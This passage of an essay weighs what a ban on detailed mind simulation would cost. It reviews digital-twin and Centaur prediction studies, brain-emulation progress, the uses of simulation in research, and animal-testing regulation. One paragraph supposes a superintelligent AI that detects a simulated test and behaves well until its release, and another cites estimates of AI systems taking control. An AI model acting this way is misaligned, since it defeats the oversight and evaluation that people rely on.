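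Oh and Gobet checked 27. They removed parts of the text step by step and measured the share of the model's learned information that remained,

R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL with the full text),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score of random guessing. R is 1 if the removal costs nothing and 0 if the model does no better than chance. Without the instructions, R was 0.84. They then also replaced the content of what participants saw and were told with placeholders such as "some points" or "a shape", while keeping the layout of each trial. R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With nothing left but the choices, it was −0.26. About three quarters of the total loss came from masking the content, so the models do rely on what the participant saw.

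They also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the forecasts in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, because each trial is independent. It did change the forecasts in a task where people choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, because each offer depended on the previous answer. A good predictor should show both results, though this is only one task of each kind.

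Forecasting the next choice is easier than producing a whole sequence of them, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out. Suppose that one of two slot machines pays out more often, and that the better machine changes halfway through. A rule that always repeats the player's last choice forecasts most trials correctly. Left to play by itself, it never switches. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play such a game on its own, some runs also failed to switch, although Centaur had forecast the next choice well. (The choices it forecast came from a simple learning program, so this part of the test involved no people.)

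In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of the number of turns. The two groups summarized the play differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) takes the optimistic view that behaviour generated by models like Centaur is often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour.

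Long forecasts require the same ability, because a model predicting years ahead must also predict Ines's choices along the way, and its errors accumulate as they do in any coarse-grained model.

### Digital twins

Centaur predicts a person's next choice from their earlier choices in the same session. The planner's problem is harder, because Ines's record is about things other than the offer in front of her. A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person would, using the information it has about them.

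Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of digital twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They took Americans who had already answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and invited them back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The team preregistered the studies, meaning they publicly fixed the outcomes and basic analysis in advance. For each of the 1,784 participants, they gave the language model GPT-4.1 all the person's earlier answers and had it answer the new questions in that person's place.

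Accuracy here is 1 minus the distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If Ines answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

| What the forecast used | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
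| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Hundreds of answers did not measurably improve accuracy beyond what age, sex, income, politics and the like already gave. They did raise the correlation, which measures whether the people who answered higher than others had twins that also answered higher. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise without accuracy improving. Two people with the same demographics feel differently about how much control they have over their lives, and answer 2 and 4. A model with only the demographics answers 3 for both, and is off by one each time. Twins that also have the hundreds of answers give 3 and 5, which are still both off by one but put the two people in the right order.

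The twins were more useful as a panel. On average, the panel's mean answer was 0.35 standard deviations from the people's mean. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as good as asking ten people chosen at random. (Squaring 0.35 gives a squared error of about 0.12 of the variance, and polling n people gives 1/n of the variance.) But the panel's error is mostly systematic, so a larger panel wouldn't remove it, whereas a poll's error shrinks as more people are asked. Asking thirty living people, where possible, would be better.

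### Interviews, and why the figures differ

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported seemingly far better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, following a script about their lives and opinions, and a language model then used the transcript to answer surveys as that person. The early version of the work became known for a figure of 85%, which is a ratio, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains. The models matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as often as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. When the models had only demographic facts, the ratio was about 70%.

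Park and colleagues have since rerun the work with Claude Opus 5.5, and they now give the raw figures.

| Source of the forecast | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with the same information, trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
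| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing by people's own consistency raises any forecast's score. Even the forecast from demographic facts, which is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, scores 76% this way. An earlier test of the twins that Peng and colleagues used scored them at 88% with a similar ratio, but the same sort of twin reached a correlation of only 0.20 in the new studies.

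The two groups also calculated correlations differently. Park's group, according to Peng and colleagues, took one person at a time and compared answers across questions, whereas Peng's group took one question at a time and compared answers across people. Suppose that nearly everyone agrees strongly that fraud is wrong and nearly everyone disagrees that parking should cost more. A model that answers 7 and 1 for everybody would match each person's pattern of answers almost perfectly, but could not distinguish Ines from her neighbour. A planner can use the first kind of correlation to learn which of several offers engineers like best, but needs the second to decide whether to hold a post for Ines or give it to somebody else.

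Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations across each person's answers and across people, using the same twins. The correlations across a person's answers were medium to large. Those across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

The questions also differed. Peng's group wrote many of its own, while Park's group took its questions from standard surveys on topics close to the interview's. Park's group removed questions that duplicated the interview's, but estimated that the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

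### Newer models

Better language models have not closed the gap. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, and no version reached a correlation above 0.23. Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1. Zhang and Ma found that several models released in 2026 matched people's answers on 17 older tasks at around 70%, about the same as earlier models.

Much of the error is in the same direction, with models giving better-informed and better-reasoned answers than people do. People who see a misleading number before being asked how many African countries there are tend to answer closer to that number, but one of Zhang and Ma's models gave the correct 54 in 99.95% of cases. About 45% of people usually refuse a vaccine in a scenario where harm from acting feels worse than harm from doing nothing. In the five models for which Zhang and Ma give the rate,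 between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused. The tendency isn't fixed, since one recent model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of 16 such biases, while the others reproduced 5 to 7.

Peng and colleagues found that the twins showed a well-known bias in favour of the default option in a famous experiment, but not in one the researchers had invented. The model's training text presumably included published descriptions of the famous experiment. The same problem could affect any test that uses a classic experiment, since its result may also have been in the training text.

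The way companies turn language models into assistants may be partly to blame. A base model has learned only to continue text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and reason correctly. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a larger collection with about 208,000 participants, from which Oh and Gobet took their 18 new experiments. In almost every comparison, the further training made the model worse at predicting people. Base models improved from one generation to the next, but the further training worsened their predictions by a growing amount. Most twins run on assistants, so their record probably understates what a language model built for prediction could do. When Binz and colleagues added facts about each participant, such as age, education and questionnaire scores, the predictions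 hardly changed. The models may already have learned more from the person's earlier choices in the session.

### Cognition or behaviour

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and reported that its internal activity matched brain scans better after it was trained on people's choices. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people remember, learn or decide. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as memories becoming easier to retrieve over time. They argue that Centaur could learn to fit such data as readily as real data. Binz and colleagues had shown that Centaur predicted people in economic games with 64% accuracy and an artificial player with only 35%, but this does not show that Centaur would fail to fit unrealistic data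 if it were trained on them.

The same group argue in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) that the 160 experiments are one task for Centaur, which reads the beginning of a story about somebody in an experiment and supplies the next word. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) add in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They described one decision task to other language models that had not been trained on choices, and these models came close to Centaur's fit. The models also matched brain scans about as well as Centaur did, which weakens the argument from brain activity.

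The dispute matters because planners often want to know what would happen if conditions changed. A causal model can answer by changing the cause and following the consequences, whereas a model of regularities in past behaviour works only if those regularities survive the change. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position* that twins asked to suppose something different tend to paraphrase their earlier opinion. They want simulated people to have explicit, causally linked beliefs, so that a person who has reasoned about housing density and about public transport could combine the two when asked about building flats near stations.

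The evidence on new situations favours neither side clearly. In the three-option game, Centaur transferred far better than the specialized model, which did specify a mechanism. Namazova and colleagues found the reverse in a card-sorting test that Centaur had not been trained on, but they had fitted the specialized model to that kind of task. A mechanism helps if it is the right one, and the right one may need very little detail. In the preprint, Binz and colleagues used Centaur's forecasts to find choices that a simple model of product comparisons got wrong. They revised the simple model into a weighted mix of two rules of thumb, which fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

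Orr and colleagues point to Soar and ACT-R, programs that model memory and decision-making in general terms, and Li and colleagues want graphs of beliefs. Both approaches model people at the level of beliefs and goals, and none of these critics asks for a simulation of neurons. If they are right, a ban limited to brain emulation and finer models would still allow the better method.

### Three causes of error

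A forecast of Ines can fail because the planner knows too little about her, because the model makes poor use of what the planner knows, or because Ines herself is inconsistent. For a predictor that gives the probability q to the answer a, the average score splits exactly into those parts:

average NLL = H(a | s) + [H(a | m) − H(a | s)] + D.

As before, m is everything the planner has measured and s is the full state of Ines's brain. H(a | s) is the best score a forecaster who knew s could get, so it measures Ines's inconsistency. H(a | m) is the best score for a forecaster who knew only m, so the bracketed term is the loss from missing data. D is how much worse the actual predictor does than one that used the same measurements perfectly.

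Suppose Ines's state fully determines her answer, and she accepts in 70% of the states consistent with her record. Inconsistency then contributes 0 and missing data 0.61. A crude predictor that forecasts a 50% chance that she accepts scores 0.69, so D is 0.08. A detailed simulation that starts from the same record can remove only the 0.08. To remove the 0.61, somebody would have to scan her brain or ask her about her promise to her father.

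So only D is evidence for detailed simulation, and only the part of D that a better predictor could not remove. Some of the experiments isolate the other parts well. Park and colleagues kept the model the same and added information, which raised accuracy from 60.4% to 72.8%, so missing data explains much of the error in demographic forecasts. The kind of information matters more than the amount. Removing four fifths of the interview lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points, and Zhang and Ma predicted personality nearly as well with a relevant selection of facts as with all of them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), which used somewhat older models, found that a person's Facebook posts did not consistently help predict their answers to a personality questionnaire, and that adding more posts didn't reliably help either.

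Other comparisons keep the information the same and change the model. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' answers, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. Oh and Gobet's models had identical records of the same people on the 18 new experiments, so the spread from 0.788 to 1.033 must come from the models. A larger or better-trained predictor removed these modelling errors without simulating anyone.

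Park and colleagues use people's agreement with themselves after two weeks, 79.5%, as the benchmark. The noise ceiling, which is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, can be higher than that. For example, someone who says yes 80% of the time gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time, but a predictor that always forecasts yes is right 80% of the time. If a person gives each answer with a fixed probability, and the most likely answer has probability p, the chance that two answers agree is between p² and p. Agreement of 79.5% therefore puts the noise ceiling between 79.5% and 89%. It could be above 89% if some people changed their minds during the two weeks.

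The best predictor, at 75.2%, is thus 4 to 14 points short of the ceiling. We can't tell how much of that gap comes from missing data and how much from D without a method known to make perfect use of the same information, and nobody has one. Oh and Gobet say their models' scores on familiar experiments fall in a narrow band that looks like a ceiling, but they concede that the models all share a training method, which may have its own limits. No participant in Psych-101 or Psych-201 appears in more than one experiment, so we can't use either collection to measure how much a person's behaviour in one task reveals about their behaviour in another.

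The error most likely to persist despite more data is in the economic games, where participants divided real money or decided whether to trust a stranger. People were fairly consistent, and their choices two weeks apart differed by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twins with full information were off by 0.29, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). The twins chose the most profitable action too often, and extra information about the person didn't change that. Training on other people's games reduced the error to 0.24, mainly by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

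Even here, the remedy does not have to be a simulated brain. Park and colleagues suspect that interviews reveal what people value but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake, and they propose measuring that behavior directly. The formula for beliefs and goals can also be corrected by lowering β or giving U some weight for fairness.

If the forecast for Ines is right with probability r, the planner earns 30 + 50r units on average. At the accuracies measured in the survey, the planner would earn 67.6 units with the best predictor and between 69.8 and 74.6 with one at the noise ceiling, so a perfect simulation would add between 2 and 7 units, not counting the computing it would use. Job offers differ from survey questions, though, and the gap could be much wider for an offer unlike any on record, where the predictors are weakest.

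## Studying minds: what emulation offers and what could replace it

Much of what an expanding civilization needs to learn has nothing to do with minds. The strength of an alloy, the output of a fusion reactor and the truth of a theorem don't depend on what anybody thinks or feels. Nobody had to model a person, for example, to build the AI hurricane model that Google DeepMind published in 2026. A simulation ban would leave mathematics, physics, chemistry and most engineering alone. The exceptions are things that people have to operate, such as a cockpit, and there the engineer is back to predicting people. (An AI that does the engineering might itself be a mind, but nobody would be running it to reproduce one.)

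A ban on detailed mind simulation would start to hinder research when the object of study is a mind. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Saad (2023) lists research that large simulations might make possible, from the causes of war to the nature of consciousness. In all of this research, an emulation has a great advantage over a living subject because researchers can copy it, change one thing in one copy, and compare the two.

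### Testing treatments

A trial comparing a drug with a placebo needs large groups because patients differ so much. In a hypothetical trial, scores on a depression scale vary between patients with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the drug improves them by 2 points on average. Researchers would need about 16 × 8² / 2² = 256 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance threshold. With emulations, they could give the drug to one copy of each patient and the placebo to another. The differences between patients would cancel, leaving only the variation in how much the drug helps each of them. If that variation has a standard deviation of 3 points, about 8 × 3² / 2² = 18 emulated patients would be enough. The researchers could also inspect any simulated cell, or restart the emulations from before the first dose and try a different drug.

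Testing Ines's medication would need more detail than an emulation of neurons and their connections contains, though predicting whether she accepts a job may need far less. A drug works by binding to molecules in and on cells, and the simplest spiking networks contain no such molecules. The human-scale model by Lu and colleagues, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, included four types of receptor but none for serotonin, the chemical messenger that the most common antidepressants affect. Those drugs also take weeks to work, and connections in the brain change during that time. The model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, so simulating six weeks of treatment would have taken between seven and fourteen years.

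There are several permitted methods, though they are slower. Researchers can run trials on consenting patients. They can also keep alive slices of brain tissue that surgeons sometimes remove, and block particular channels or activate particular receptors in them. A statistical model of past trials can forecast symptom scores for a new dose. Saad also suggests experimenting on simulated patients that are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences. This would be enough to test whether a drug harms cells or reaches its target. It might even be enough to study mood, since a model can predict how patients will rate their despair without feeling any, if there are ratings to fit it to. There are no such ratings for a drug with a wholly new mechanism, so the emulation would be most useful for studying those drugs.

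Saad imagines a psychological treatment that only simulations could reveal and that would reduce future suffering by 1%. With trillions of people alive in the future, a ban that prevented its discovery would be a catastrophe by suffering-focused values too. The suffering reducers who asked for the ban therefore have their own reason to consider an exception for medicine.

### Societies and their values

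The 21st century happens only once, so nobody can observe how often a century like it ends in nuclear war. Saad proposes simulating many variants of it and counting. The simulated people would have to resemble real ones closely enough for the count to be informative, and a planner might conclude that they must be emulations. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for spiking networks, emulating eight billion people would take 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second, or about 2.5 × 10³⁷ operations to simulate the century once. A civilization powered by stars might have enough computing power for that, but it would still lack the starting states of eight billion brains. It would have to invent most of them from population statistics, which models that need less computation also use.

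Social scientists have learned from very crude models. In 1971, as Saad recounts, the economist Thomas Schelling gave simulated agents a simple rule for moving house, with a slight preference for neighbours of their own kind. Nothing in the model resembled a mind. To his surprise, a mixed population became segregated. More recent simulations use language models as the agents, beginning with a group of 25 in 2023. Saad thinks researchers could already build such societies on a large scale, and expects that most large social simulations will contain no conscious minds.

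When language models stand in for people in economic games, they choose the most profitable action more often than people do. A simulated society of them would therefore give wrong estimates of how much people trust and punish each other. Adding more agents would not fix this, but fitting the models to data from more human games might.

Much of the research on war doesn't require simulating minds either. Saad cites a 2022 estimate, based on simulations of the world's food supply, that five billion people would die in a large nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Whether such a war starts may depend on what a few leaders decide on a particular night, but emulating those leaders would again require brain scans that nobody has.

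Saad finds simulation especially promising for studying how values change, because the historical data are sparse and noisy. A civilization would like to know which values can last for a million years, and whether one set could shut out the rest for good. Part of the answer comes from equations. Let p be the share of people who hold a value, and suppose that people tend to copy the majority. A standard model of conformity gives the share in the next generation as

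p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where D measures how strongly people conform. With D = 0.3, a value that 55% of people hold rises to 55.7% in a generation and eventually takes over, while one that 45% hold falls to 44.3% and eventually dies out. Whichever value wins is then locked in, in the sense that a few dissenters cannot dislodge it.

The equation does not supply D, and it does not cover values that nobody has thought of yet. Surveys and experiments can measure D for human beings. An AI-run civilization would presumably consist largely of beings unlike any that have lived, such as digital minds that copy themselves and never die, and it could learn D for them by observing them instead of running detailed simulations. But without the simulations, it would lose the chance to find out that a way of life would turn out badly before committing itself to it.

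### Possible minds

Tomasik expects scientists to go beyond existing minds. They might simulate organisms that could have evolved but did not, to explore the whole space of minds. He also imagines decillions (1 decillion is 10³³) of learning programs self-aware enough to feel pain. He doubts that narrow goals would prevent this, because even an AI whose only goal was making paperclips would need science and might experiment on sentient creatures.

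A behavioural predictor can't learn about minds that never existed, because they left no records. Saad gives the example of researchers simulating the evolution of creatures much like us under many different conditions. If the creatures' basic moral beliefs varied widely, that would suggest that ours are partly an accident of our ancestry, which would matter to anyone deciding what moral beliefs to give an AI. If the beliefs came out the same every time, there would be less reason to worry. Moral philosophers can only guess at the result because they have a single human history to study. Experiments with simple artificial agents can show which strategies tend to evolve, but evolving a strategy of sharing food is very different from coming to believe that sharing is right.

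Even so, the number of simulations need not be astronomical. A random sample of 250,000 possible minds is enough to estimate how common a trait is with a standard error of at most 0.1 percentage points, because the error for n samples is at most 0.5/√n. A decillion runs would make sense only for finding an extremely rare property, and a capable civilization would work out which designs could have that property and examine those rather than sample at random.

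A ban on simulation could not sensibly extend to testing new kinds of AI worker. A civilization that wants such workers has to try out candidates, which means running them. Forbidding this would forbid the workers too, so the rule would restrict which minds may exist, and the civilization would lose far more than it would under a ban on simulation.

### Consciousness

For the research above, researchers can at least look for a substitute that is not conscious. Substitutes are harder to use in research on consciousness itself, because a subject that is surely not conscious may be the wrong one to study.

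Saad notes that there is no consensus on which things are conscious, and argues that digital subjects could provide new evidence. Researchers could record and alter their inner workings more easily than a brain's, run them faster, and copy them exactly. For example, some theorists think a person sees something consciously only when signals travel back from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. Nobody can remove just those return connections from a living person and then restore them, but researchers could remove them from one copy of an emulation, show the same picture to that copy and an unaltered one, and compare their reports.

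An unconscious program could not replace the emulation, because it has no experience for the experimenter to remove. It could still be a useful control, since a proposed test of consciousness that gives a positive result for a pocket calculator is flawed. But such controls only catch false positives, so researchers also need subjects in which consciousness is present, or comes and goes.

This difficulty also affects the other sciences. Saad's unconscious patients are an acceptable substitute only if somebody can tell which simulated patients are unconscious, and that is what consciousness research is meant to find out. The drafters of a ban face the same problem, because they may forbid more than they need to until they know where minds begin. A modest amount of consciousness research could reduce what is lost under the whole ban, and forbidding that research could increase the loss.

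The loss is smaller than it first appears because living people are conscious, can consent, and can describe what they experience. Researchers already compare pictures that volunteers notice with ones they miss, and brains under anaesthesia with the same brains awake. These experiments are cruder than cutting one set of connections, but nobody seriously doubts that their subjects are conscious.

The other is that an emulation's reports would be poor evidence of whether it is conscious. If it reproduces the causes of a person's speech, it will say that it is conscious whenever the person would have said so, whether or not it feels anything. Experiments on emulations can therefore show which mechanisms affect what a subject reports, but they cannot by themselves show that a computation has experiences, because someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue would predict the same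 reports. So emulation helps to decide between theories that disagree about which processing matters, but it helps much less to settle whether computers can be conscious at all.

If the ban covers only minds that suffer, researchers could still study vision or memory in an emulated volunteer who was comfortable throughout, and would lose mainly the study of pain and fear. A ban on all detailed mind simulation would leave them with only living subjects.

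### How far emulation has come

Nobody can yet run any of these experiments on an emulated human. In a September 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues divide emulation into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and running a model built from the results.

Mapping has advanced fastest. Researchers slice a dead brain into sheets tens of nanometres thick, photograph each under an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from sheet to sheet. The map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, finished in 1986 after about 15 years of work, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron, because AI programs do most of the tracing and people only correct the mistakes. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and neurons in mammals are harder to trace. Correcting the map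 of a single large neuron in a mouse's cortex took about 40 hours. A newer AI system reportedly sped up such corrections 84-fold, so the price may keep falling steeply.

Recording neural activity is much further behind. Researchers have not recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once in any animal. They have reached about half in the worm, about 80% in the zebrafish larva, and about 1% in the mouse, at one or two measurements a second. In people, they can record hundreds of cells at a time, during surgery or through implants. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes reach only small regions. Anyone emulating a person would have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry.

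| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Computer for a simplified real-time run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | The whole nervous system, in several animals | A home computer |
| Fly | About 140,000 in the brain | The whole brain and nerve cord | One graphics processor |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | A small cluster, with 1–2 terabytes of memory |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | A cluster close in size to the largest built for AI |

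The computing estimates in the last column, from Zanichelli and colleagues, assume simple neurons with at most five electrical compartments each. They leave out the brain's non-neuronal cells, the slower chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave, and lasting changes to connections, without which an emulation could not form new memories. Arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle. On these assumptions, a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of working memory. At that rate a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, and the supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes. But the data have to travel between thousands of chips at every time step, and the links between chips have sped up far more slowly than the chips themselves.

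Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for nearly forty years. The best whole-animal model that the survey describes simulates 136 of the 300 neurons in a virtual body with 96 muscles, and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards a chemical. Researchers have also trained networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring diagram. These networks forecast neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Forecasting the full test, which lasts about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

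Fly models have done better. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues (one of whom co-wrote the survey) built a network of over 127,000 neurons from the map of a fly's brain, with a single adjustable number that set the strength of every synapse. They tuned that number to match one fact about feeding, and 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming then agreed with experiments. The 2026 fly network by Minnick and colleagues added the nerve cord. At human scale, the 2026 simulation by Feng and colleagues had about twice as many synapses as the earlier one by Lu and colleagues, but this is progress in computing more than in emulation, since neither network reproduces an actual person's wiring.

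### Learning which details matter

Shiu's result suggests that a simulation can leave out a great deal. The network had no chemical signals beyond excitation and inhibition and no direct electrical links between neurons, and its neurons stayed silent until stimulated. It still predicted which neurons a fly needs for feeding. But feeding and grooming depend on short, well-studied circuits, and a fly's mood or its memory of a lost fight might depend on what the network omits.

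Experiments on the worm C. elegans give a reason for caution about emulating a brain from its wiring diagram. Researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often went where the diagram did not predict, because some diffuse between cells instead of crossing synapses. A model built from the wiring alone would have missed these signals, however accurate the wiring.

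Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of necessary details a strictly empirical question and propose to answer it by starting with too much detail. Scientists would collect data on the wiring, chemistry and activity of a single worm, zebrafish larva or fly and build the fullest model they can. They would then remove one ingredient at a time, leaving out those the model doesn't need to behave like the animal. Lappalainen and colleagues did something like this in 2024 with 45,000 simulated neurons of the fly's visual system. The neurons were very simple and did not fire spikes, yet the network detected motion much as a fly does. It stopped doing so when they disrupted the wiring or mixed up excitatory and inhibitory connections.

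The best scientific argument against a total ban on emulations is that the direct way to find out which coarse models can safely replace emulations is to compare them with one. A living animal is an even better standard for finding out whether a coarse model fails, but it helps less with finding out why. The missing ingredient could be any of hundreds, and researchers can't switch most of them off separately in a mammal. In people, ethics rules out nearly all such experiments.

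This method can mislead because many different settings of a brain model's parameters can produce the same activity. Someone who removes an ingredient and then readjusts the rest may restore the right behaviour for the wrong reasons, and discover the error only in a situation that nobody had tested. The results may also fail to carry over from small animals to large ones. Most of the worm's neurons, for instance, signal by gradual changes in voltage, whereas most of ours fire spikes.

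Still, this research has to succeed only once, and like the runs that train a surrogate model, it would serve every later use. A ban would deprive science of much less if it began after the research was done. How many human-like emulations the research would take depends on how much scientists can learn from flies and mice, and there is little evidence on that yet.

### Would superintelligence make these simulations pointless?

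An AI far more capable than any human scientist might not need simulations, because it could work out the answers from theory. A ban on research simulations would then have no downside. Saad thinks it is unsafe to assume this and gives six reasons, which apply differently to a civilization that AI already runs.

Three of them concern the period before superintelligence is widely available. Brain emulations might be the first machines as capable as people, with superintelligence still decades away. Safety worries might stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Or superintelligence might exist but cost so much that researchers use simulations instead. All three would keep research simulations useful for some time, but none applies to a civilization that superintelligent AI is spreading among the stars. Saad already thought the emulation scenario less plausible in 2023, and it looks weaker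 still now that AI systems write most of the code at leading AI companies, while emulation has progressed about as far as the fly.

The fourth reason is that developers may test a superintelligent AI in a simulated world before they release it. Such a test might well require convincing people in that world, since an AI that recognized crude imitations would know that it was being tested and could behave well until its release. Detail is useful here, but the simulated people only need to talk and act believably, and a good behavioural predictor might achieve that without reproducing anyone's brain. The developers could also examine the AI's workings directly.

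The other two reasons are that even a superintelligence has limited computing power, and that some processes are too chaotic for exact long-range prediction. It would therefore have to approximate, and Saad points out that simulations are often a good way to do so. This is probably right, but it does not favour detailed simulations. An AI without enough computing power to simulate a society exactly from physics would also struggle to simulate it neuron by neuron, so limited computing power is a reason to choose the coarsest model that works. Weather forecasters have already moved in this direction with their fast surrogate models.

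Saad's argument succeeds in its limited aim of showing that research simulations deserve attention. But Saad counts many systems without conscious minds as simulations, and the argument gives no reason to think that the simulations a superintelligence finds useful would be detailed simulations of minds. Some estimates in the same work even count against that idea. If large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, Saad puts the chance that nobody runs them on a large scale at about 25%. About 15 points of that come from the chance that AI systems take control and choose not to run them, and about 5 from the chance of a universal human ban.

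No amount of intelligence can make up for a missing measurement. To learn which receptors matter for despair, for example, a superintelligence would have to study patients, tissue, or an emulation built from data on patients and tissue. It would need fewer experiments than we do, because it would choose better ones.

### The case of animal testing

Scientists have already had to give up useful experiments because the subjects suffer. Tomasik proposes a compromise over painful algorithms that relies on an ethics committee, and he compares it with disputes over animal testing. He adds that the same arrangement would work for psychological experiments on conscious artificial minds.

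The European Union regulates animal testing more strictly for cosmetics than for research. In medical and basic research, scientists may use animals if no other method will work and an authority approves the project, which is close to what Tomasik has in mind. The EU makes no such exception for cosmetics. It banned animal tests of finished cosmetics in 2004 and of their ingredients in 2009. Since March 2013, companies also may not sell cosmetics in the EU if they or their suppliers tested them on animals to meet EU cosmetics rules, wherever the tests took place.

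The last deadline came before every animal test had a replacement. Laboratories could test for skin irritation on layers of human skin grown from cells. They had no full replacement for tests of harm that builds up over months of use or affects a pregnancy, and assessors still have to combine cell tests, computer models and estimates of how much of a substance enters the body. Companies still went on making cosmetics, and European sales have grown since 2013, partly because ingredients tested before the deadlines stayed legal and the ban mainly affected new ones. The real loss from the ban is the ingredients that companies never developed, which sales figures don't measure.

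The ban also covers less than its wording suggests. In 2023 the EU's General Court ruled, in a case about two sunscreen ingredients, that the general law on chemicals can require animal tests even for substances used only in cosmetics. A simulation ban that covered research but not, say, safety testing could fail in the same way.

Regulators have moved more slowly in medicine, by removing requirements to use animals. Saad notes that a 2022 US law ended the federal mandate to test new drugs on animals before people. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal tests for antibody drugs and some others, and to rely more on computer models and on human cells grown into miniature organs. Some replacements work better than animal tests. Saad cites a 2017 comparison in which computer simulations based on human data were more accurate than animal experiments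 at predicting which drugs would harm the heart.

That success is less encouraging for a simulation ban than it looks. Animals are rather poor models of human patients, so a substitute had to beat only a modest standard. A faithful emulation of the patient would set a much higher one. The winning method was also a detailed simulation, but of a heart, which harms nobody. The developers of the new methods could check them against decades of results from animals and patients, but if a ban came before the first human emulation, there would be no emulation results to check its substitutes against.

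In other respects, the comparison may overstate the burden of a ban. Laboratories had to change routines built around animals, but no science yet depends on emulated people, so a civilization that agreed to a ban early would never have to abandon an established method. It would also have a very long time to improve the alternatives, and the EU's experience with skin tests suggests that a deadline helps.

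## Planning against rivals

Unlike Ines, a rival wants to defeat the planner, and it gains whenever the planner's forecasts are wrong. Tomasik imagines warring AIs that would search through simulated battles, and he compares them with the computer opponent in the strategy game *Total War: Rome II*, whose searches simulate only primitive actions. He thinks the AIs' simulations would matter far more morally because they would model battles in fine detail. If he is right that accuracy demands such detail, a ban on such simulations would weaken a civilization's planning when a mistake could destroy it.

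Planning does require many imagined futures. It is less obvious that each of them needs a detailed mind in it.

### How tree search uses a forecast of the rival

Suppose the planner's fleet faces a rival's fleet near a moon. A tree search starts from the current state, which describes where both fleets are and what fuel and weapons they have. The program lists the planner's possible moves. For each move, it forecasts the rival's possible replies and gives each a probability. Every pair of move and reply leads to a new state, from which the program repeats the process. After a few rounds it stops and estimates how good each final state is, with a formula or a neural network trained on earlier games. It then works backwards, giving each move the average value of the states it may lead to:

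Q(s, a) = Σ P(b | s, a) · V(s′), summed over the rival's replies b,

where s is the state, a is the planner's move, s′ is the state that follows, and V(s′) is its estimated value. The planner makes the move with the highest Q. Monte Carlo tree search saves work by sampling continuations instead of listing them all, and it samples promising moves more often.

The rival enters this calculation only through P(b | s, a), the probability that it responds with b when the planner takes action a in state s. If fear makes the rival withdraw 60% of the time, the search needs that probability and no other details about the fear. The state must record anything that will change the rival's later responses, such as whether the planner has already deceived it, but a single entry can do that.

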